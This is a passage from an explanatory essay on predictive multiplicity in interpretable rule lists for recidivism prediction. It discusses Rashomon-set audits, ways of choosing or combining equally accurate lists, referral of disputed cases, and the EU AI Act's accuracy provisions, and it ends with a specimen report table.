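Since 29% of the test group reoffended, this amounts to about 200 fewer false alarms and about 75 more missed reoffenders. The rise in plain accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, hardly changes. The rule also benefits from the training data, in which about 55% of people reoffended. Models trained on these data may predict reoffending too readily, and any rule that favours "no" would offset some of that. Singh and Castillo make a similar point, but add that anyone building such a tool would face the same shortage of confirmed non-reoffenders among recent releases.

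### Longer lists and other data

For rule lists, the evidence still comes from one county, one split of the data and a maximum length of three. The 29% figure may not be typical, since Marx and colleagues found a wide range across eight datasets. Removing the 998 extra reoffenders could change the figure even for Broward County, because the audit's reoffending rate of 44.8% shows that it used the faulty file.

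Longer lists could raise ambiguity, because they can single out smaller groups, or reduce it, because they may lower the error limit. The lists that Angelino and colleagues learned from the same source had an average test error of 33.5%. If the best longer list had a training error of 33.5%, a tolerance of one percentage point would set the limit at 34.5%, and the audit's reference, at 34.8%, would no longer qualify.

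The choice of terms may matter even more than length. *Falling Trees* offers some evidence for this. Its approximate search for falling rule lists found an average of 83 lists on COMPAS with one feature per term and 2,159 with up to two, at the same tolerance. On a second recidivism dataset, from a forecasting competition run by the US National Institute of Justice, the average rose from about 17 to 1,015. Many of the extra lists may make nearly the same predictions as the original ones, and *Falling Trees* reports their accuracy and size but not their ambiguity or discrepancy.

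Heile and colleagues' modified tree search could find the complete set of longer rule lists that an audit needs, but they did not conduct an audit.

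## Deciding whether to trust and use one rule list

A court can read every rule in a short rule list. It can also learn from an audit like the one by Mata and colleagues that 29% of defendants would get a different prediction from some other list with nearly the same accuracy. It still has to decide whether to use the list and what to do about those defendants.

### What a readable list can justify

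A rule list's prediction for a defendant comes directly from the rule that applies to that defendant. Models that nobody can read need a post-hoc explanation instead, which is an approximate account produced by a second method. The 34-year-old man with five adult offences can check that the second rule of the priors list covers him. But he can't tell from the list why the court used it instead of the youth list, which predicts that he will not reoffend.

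A readable list also does not show what causes reoffending. Marx and colleagues read Breiman's essay as a warning against drawing that kind of conclusion from a single model, and *Can we Agree?* (2023) applies the same argument to post-hoc explanations. A rule list avoids the risk of an inaccurate explanation, but readers can still draw that kind of conclusion from it. For example, the priors list leaves out age, but this does not mean that age does not matter.

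Models can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision, even when each explanation is correct about its own model. Marx and colleagues see evidence of this conflict as a safeguard against "unwarranted rationalization", where a clear explanation makes a decision look better justified than it is.

Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, writing that the Rashomon effect brings "both magic and consternation, but mostly magic". Having many good models lets people require fairness or monotonicity (a worse record never lowers the predicted risk) without losing performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise treats the models in a Rashomon set as descriptions of the data, so nobody has to assume that any one of them is the truth. On this view, a court needs an accurate list and a good reason for preferring it, but does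 not need to claim that the list is the only correct one.

The toy dataset shows what such a reason could be. Here a false alarm is a "yes" prediction for someone who is negative, and a miss is a "no" prediction for someone who is positive.

| List | False alarms | Misses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| A-and-B | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| A-or-B | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| B | 15 | 19 | 34 |

The A-and-B list and the A-or-B list are equally accurate, but the second produces six times as many false alarms. If a false alarm is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a miss, the A-and-B list is the best of the four. If it is less than about 0.8 times as bad, the A-or-B list is best. The B list is never best, because it produces more false alarms and more misses than the A list. Because the four lists are almost equally accurate, a fairly mild view about which mistake is worse is enough to choose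 one, and a court could state that view to anyone affected.

This reply works only if someone actually made the choice. A developer who ran CORELS once and kept the result has no such reason to give the 34-year-old man. Also, "without losing performance" refers to average performance across everyone, so an equally accurate replacement can still reverse the decision about him.

### Reporting disagreement beside test error

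Marx and colleagues want developers to report disagreement between models alongside test error. They do not endorse any general method of resolving these disagreements and would rather have people with a stake in the decision settle them case by case. Hsu and Calmon suggest putting measures of disagreement in model cards, the short documents that developers publish to describe a model's purpose and performance.

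Hsu and Calmon also propose showing stakeholders a few conflicting models. When there are two possible outcomes, two models are enough to show the conflict for any one person. The developer could print the reference rule list next to one that makes the opposite prediction for the defendant. Both would fit on a page, and a defence lawyer could argue about which rules make more sense for this client. With two neural networks, the lawyer could compare little except their outputs.

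Reporting predictive multiplicity takes little extra work once an analyst has the Rashomon set, but it does not change any decision. The figures depend on the search method, the model class and the tolerance, so a report has to state all three.

### Choosing by a second aim

Ganesh and colleagues describe choosing from a Rashomon set as searching instead of optimising. Some requirements are hard to write into a training objective, and clients change their minds about others. An analyst who already has every rule list within the tolerance can discard those that break a firm requirement, rank the rest by a second aim, and check the top-ranked list on fresh data.

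Requirements based on domain knowledge are the easiest to apply to rule lists, because anyone can read the rules. A monotonicity requirement would exclude the priors list because of how it treats juvenile misdemeanours. But such requirements do not always reduce the conflict. On the toy data, requiring that neither feature lower the predicted risk excludes the classifier that enters the set at a tolerance of 12 points, but all four lists in the table above meet this requirement.

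Marx and colleagues support using a second aim if it is a "bona fide" goal and not just a way to select one model. A second aim may still leave more than one model, since 102 of their classifiers remained nearly tied on fairness. Standard statistical tie-breakers, such as criteria that reward simpler models, are meant to improve performance on new data. They cannot do so if the tied models would all perform equally well on that data.

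Stability is another possible aim. A user may distrust an algorithm that produces completely different rules after a small change in the data. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, offer a way to trade stability against accuracy. Their models are rule sets for predicting a number, in which every rule that applies adds an amount to the prediction. The method starts with about 1,000 candidate rules from many decision trees, each trained on a different resample of the data, and records the share pᵣ of resamples in which each rule r appears. It then chooses a set S of at most k rules:

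minimise the training loss of S, subject to Σ pᵣ over the rules in S ≥ s

A high value of s forces the method to choose rules that keep reappearing. Lowering s step by step shows how much accuracy rises with each loss of stability.

Liu and Mazumder trained sets of nine rules on five different splits of one dataset. SIRUS, an algorithm that selects rules only for stability, found two rules that appeared in all five sets, and its models explained 74% of the variation in new outcomes. RuleFit, which selects only for accuracy, explained 85%, but none of its rules appeared in all five sets. MOSS, which selects for both, found four rules that appeared in all five sets and explained 83%. Over about 30 datasets, the most stable setting of MOSS explained 2% less variation than FIRE, an accurate competitor, but its stability score was 190% higher.

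That score measures the share of rules that two models have in common, not the share of people for whom they agree. Two differently worded rules can match the same people, and two lists can contain the same rules in a different order and make different predictions. Someone choosing a rule list with defendants' interests in mind should therefore compare predictions as well as rules across resamples. Even the best list may not win in most resamples. If an analyst resampled the toy data and chose the classifier with the fewest errors each time, the A list would win outright in only about 40% of samples.

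Liu and Mazumder mention the more direct approach of finding the most stable model within an error tolerance, but this is much harder to compute for their models. For short rule lists, finding that model is easy once CorelsEnum has listed the Rashomon set.

### Picking a flattering list

The freedom to choose also makes fairwashing easier, which means presenting a model, or an explanation of it, that makes decisions look more justifiable than they are. Ganesh and colleagues review studies in which researchers searched among good models for ones with better fairness scores or more acceptable explanations. A vendor worried about complaints of age discrimination could pick a list like the priors list, which does not mention age, without saying that it looked at thousands of others.

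This can happen by accident too. Suppose 20 lists all have a true gap of 10 percentage points between two groups, and the test data measure each gap with an independent standard error of 3.5 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will then be about 3.5 points on average. Lists tested on the same people have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the smallest measured gap will still usually be below that list's true gap.

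A developer can guard against this by fixing the second aim, its measure and the tolerance before the search, then measuring the chosen list again on new data. The developer can also publish the range of scores across the whole set. Haghighat and colleagues point to a method by Coker, Rudin and King that reports such a range for any statistic. If the chosen list has a gap of 3 points and the others range from 2 to 15, readers will know that the low gap resulted from the choice of list and can ask what else that choice changed.

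### Taking a vote

An analyst can also keep all the lists and let them vote. On the toy data at a tolerance of 2 points, the three distinct classifiers vote two to one for "yes" on people with only A and two to one for "no" on people with only B, so the vote gives the A list. At 4 points, the B list joins and both votes tie two to two. At 12 points, a fifth classifier breaks both ties, and the vote gives the A list again.

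The result of a vote depends as much on which lists are counted as on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 2 points, the A list still wins if the analyst counts all ten written lists. But if the analyst counts only the six lists left after CorelsEnum's checks, the vote on people with only A is tied at three each. Merging duplicates before the vote avoids this.

Voting makes a prediction depend less on one developer's choice of model, but it may not make the prediction more accurate. Haghighat and colleagues compared several ways of combining 25 good models on four datasets. On COMPAS, a majority vote was 0.12% more accurate than averaging the models' estimates. The best single model was 0.43% more accurate than averaging, and picking a model at random for each person was 3.29% less accurate.

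Fisher and colleagues raise a more basic objection: many different ensembles may fit the data equally well, so voting only replaces the choice of model with the choice of ensemble. The toy votes support this objection, since their result depends on the tolerance and on how the analyst counts. Voting also makes the classifier harder to read, because nobody can follow a vote of 5,000 lists. However, a vote of short lists is itself a classifier, which someone could try to write as one list.

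When the lists tie or otherwise disagree, the decision could go in the person's favour. Marx and colleagues suggest this option, and Singh and Castillo tested it on Catalan prison data. On the toy data at a tolerance of 2 points, predicting "no" whenever any list predicts "no" gives the A-and-B list, which makes 9 fewer false alarms and 11 more misses than the A list. That may be a good trade-off for a bail court, but the court should defend it as a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

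### Referring disputed cases

If the lists conflict about someone, the court can set their predictions aside and ask a person to decide. On the toy data, at a tolerance of 4 points, the court would refer the 40 people with exactly one feature. The A list is wrong about 12 of the other 60, an error of 20%, compared with 30% on all 100 people.

That improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases. The A list would have been right about 22 of the 40 people it no longer decides, and if the reviewer is also right about 22, the error over all 100 people is still 30%. A reviewer who gets 28 right brings it down to 24%, but probably needs information beyond the values of A and B to do so, such as a job offer or a place in a treatment programme.

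Referring more people does not always improve the predictions for the rest. At a tolerance of 12 points, the 20 people with both features also have conflicting predictions. Sending them to the reviewer leaves 40 people for the list, which is wrong about eight of them, so its error is still 20%. The court would have 50% more cases to review.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, published in September 2026, proposes a score for deciding which cases to refer:

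score = |average estimate − 50%| − average change in the models' estimates when the input changes slightly

A low score means that the models' average is close to even, or that small changes to the input move their estimates a lot. Cases below a threshold go to a person. (One formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but its algorithm is correct.)

The tests used fine-tuned language models. When judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, 100 models combined misjudged 17.4% of cases, and a high enough threshold sent nearly all those cases to review. At the threshold chosen for comparing ensemble sizes, about 40% of a single model's mistakes were not sent to review, compared with 25% for three models and 15% for all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models.

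The results may not carry over to rule lists that predict reoffending. The paper sets the threshold by allowing a referral rate of up to the error rate plus 15 percentage points. For a list with an error of 34.8%, this would allow about half of all defendants to be referred. The paper also assumes that the reviewer gives the correct answer. An expert can usually do so when judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but can't know whether a defendant will be arrested again in the next two years.

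Referral can also burden some groups more than others. Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions much more often among African-Americans in one dataset, so a court that referred every disputed case there would make them wait for a second decision more often than others. Whether this harms or protects them depends on what the review is like.

### Making the models agree

Haghighat and colleagues (2026) try to remove the conflicts by correcting the models. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, develops the procedure by Roth and colleagues for reconciling probability forecasts:

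1. Find the two models whose estimates differ most on held-out cases.
2. Find the cases where one model's estimate is higher than the other's by more than a set amount.
3. Check which model is further from the actual outcomes of those cases.
4. Shift that model's estimates towards the outcomes and towards the average of all the models. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error.
5. Repeat with the next pair until the models nearly agree or no shift helps.

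On COMPAS, the method reduced the disagreement rate (the average share of cases on which two models' estimates differ by more than five percentage points) by 99.77%. Accuracy was 0.73% lower than with a plain average of the original models. On the other three datasets, disagreement fell by at least 90% and accuracy rose slightly. Much of this agreement is by design, because the method pulls the models towards a common average. The distance between the predictions and the outcomes of similar people fell by only about 2% on COMPAS.

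When lists agree after this kind of correction, the prediction they agree on can depend on just two people's outcomes, as the toy lists show. Suppose the lists output risks. For people with only A, the A list gives a risk of 67.5% and the A-and-B list gives 35%, an average of 51.3%. If 11 of 20 such people in a held-out sample are positive (55%), the A-and-B list is further off, so the procedure corrects that list. Giving equal weight to the observed rate and the lists' average raises its estimate to 53.1%, and both lists now predict yes. If only 9 of the 20 are positive (45%), the procedure instead lowers the A list's estimate to 48.1%, and both lists predict no.

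Two other methods did less on their own. Local patching shifts a model's estimate for a person if most of its errors on similar people are in the same direction. By itself, it reduced disagreement on COMPAS by 19% and accuracy by 1.82%, perhaps because Haghighat and colleagues used only five similar people for each correction. Outlier correction changes the label of any training case that nearly all the good models get wrong, then retrains the models. This makes sense for clerical errors, but in reoffending data many of these labels are correct and belong to people who did not reoffend even though the models predicted they would.

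On the toy data at a tolerance of 2 points, outlier correction would change 12 labels: the four negatives with both features and the eight positives with neither. The A list's measured error would drop from 30% to 18%, but its predictions would stay the same. Correction would also remove the same 12 errors from each rival, so the set and the disagreement would not change. This fits the finding by Haghighat and colleagues that outlier correction alone does not consistently reduce disagreement.

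Their 25 models were logistic regressions, tree ensembles and neural networks, not rule lists. They proposed training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions but did not test this. That step matters most to someone who wants a rule list, and several short lists might imitate the reconciled predictions about equally well.

### When an arbitrary choice wrongs someone

All these responses assume that it is bad for a decision to depend on the choice of model. But Creel and Hellman, whose argument Ganesh and colleagues discuss, argue that arbitrariness alone does not make a hiring decision legally or morally wrong. They worry more about a whole sector using the same system, because anyone the system rejects is then shut out of the whole sector.

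Suppose "yes" on the toy data means that a bank approves a loan. If four banks all use the A list, an applicant with only B gets four rejections. If each bank uses a different one of the four lists, two of them approve the loan. Variety among models helps this applicant, and a law that made every bank use the most accurate list would eliminate that variety. Variety doesn't help applicants with neither feature, because all four lists reject them.

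Ganesh and colleagues argue that arbitrariness is more serious when people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere, as is common in law and medicine. A defendant, for example, cannot apply to another court. They borrow an analogy from Gomez and colleagues, who compare a developer's arbitrary choice of model to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. Hsu and Calmon raise a similar concern about sectors where a few companies or the government make most of the decisions. One of their examples is algorithmic grading of exams that control entry to higher education, where one arbitrary choice can shut a student out.

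One could object that a published rule list differs from a coin flip because it treats people with the same record alike, and they know the rules in advance. If the evidence about a person is evenly balanced, either decision has equal support and the court has to make one of them. Some scholars recommend openly randomising such decisions so that the same people do not lose every time. The public seems unlikely to welcome this. Ganesh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues that found a strong aversion to any randomness in automated decisions.

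The reply is reasonable as far as consistency goes, but anyone who gives it concedes that the evidence is weak. People with only A in the toy data have a 55% chance of being positive. If a court detains one of them, the better complaint is that a 55% chance is a poor reason to detain anyone, which would be true even if no other list existed. Ganesh and colleagues make the related point that looking at alternative models adds little if the data are too noisy to support a reliable decision. So in a bail court, widespread disagreement among lists is mainly a warning that the predictions themselves are unreliable.

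### The EU AI Act and individual accuracy

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that European law is already relevant to this. The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, employment and access to essential services, and some that help law enforcement assess a person's risk of reoffending. Article 15(1) requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not define accuracy, but the European Commission has told the bodies writing the technical standards that it means more than the share of correct predictions.

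The paper also cites two documentation requirements. Annex IV(3) requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to tell the authorities about its "degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13(3)(b) requires the instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system, to cover its performance regarding specific persons "when appropriate". The paper argues that equally accurate models cannot make a reliable prediction about someone if they conflict about that person, so the conflict ratio is a suitable measure of individual performance. Providers could store a few alternative models so that deployers can calculate the ratio for each new case, and deployers should involve a human when it is high.

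The legal step is the weaker one. Both provisions of the Act refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but the paper's quotations omit "or groups of persons". A provider could answer that it has reported accuracy by age and sex, and that the Act requires nothing more detailed. The paper sometimes says that the Act requires information about individuals and sometimes says only that the required information might include it. It also acknowledges that the Act gives no criteria for choosing the individuals, and that its own advice to deployers goes beyond their current obligations. The proposal looks more like a sensible way to meet a vague duty than something the Act clearly requires.

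Some of the paper's experiments also have a technical problem. Their tolerance of 10 points is wide enough, for short rule lists on the COMPAS data, to admit the list that always predicts no.

According to the paper, most of the high-risk duties begin to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2027. These dates may no longer hold, because EU legislators were still considering the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would postpone these duties, when the paper was written. The standards bodies had planned to publish the technical standards in 2025, but the paper gave the second half of 2026 as the earliest likely date. No court had yet interpreted the provisions.

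### A specimen report

A developer can summarize a rule list and its competing lists in a short table. This example describes the A list as if a court were considering whether to use it. A real report would also include the test error and break down the disputed cases by demographic group.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 100 people, 44 of them positive; no separate test set |
| Model class | Rule lists of length three or less, using the terms A, B and "A and B"; no minimum number of people per rule |
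| Reference model | "If A, predict yes; otherwise, predict no" |
| Training error | 30%, compared with 44% for always predicting no |
| Error tolerance | 4 percentage points of training error, with results at 2 and 12 points for comparison |
| Reason for the tolerance | The A list's lead over the B list is 4 points, with a standard error of 6.3 points. At 12 points, even well-supported predictions come into dispute. |
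| Search method | Exact: all 62 ways to write a list, with identical classifiers merged |
| Rashomon set | Four distinct classifiers |
| Ambiguity | 40% (40% at 2 points, 60% at 12 points) |
| Discrepancy | 40% (20% at 2 points, 40% at 12 points) |
| Disputed cases | The 40 people with exactly one feature. Two of the four classifiers contradict the A list about each of them, and the A list is wrong about 45% of them. |
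| Other cases | 60 people. All four classifiers agree, and they are wrong about 20%. |
| Second aim | None. The A list has the lowest total cost if false alarms and misses count equally. |
| Action | Use the A list for the 60 people without a conflict, and let them contest errors. Refer the other 40 to a reviewer who has the full case file, the A list and the B list. Record the reviewer's decisions and the outcomes, and stop using the list if the reviewer does no better than the list on the disputed cases and the court cannot accept that error. |
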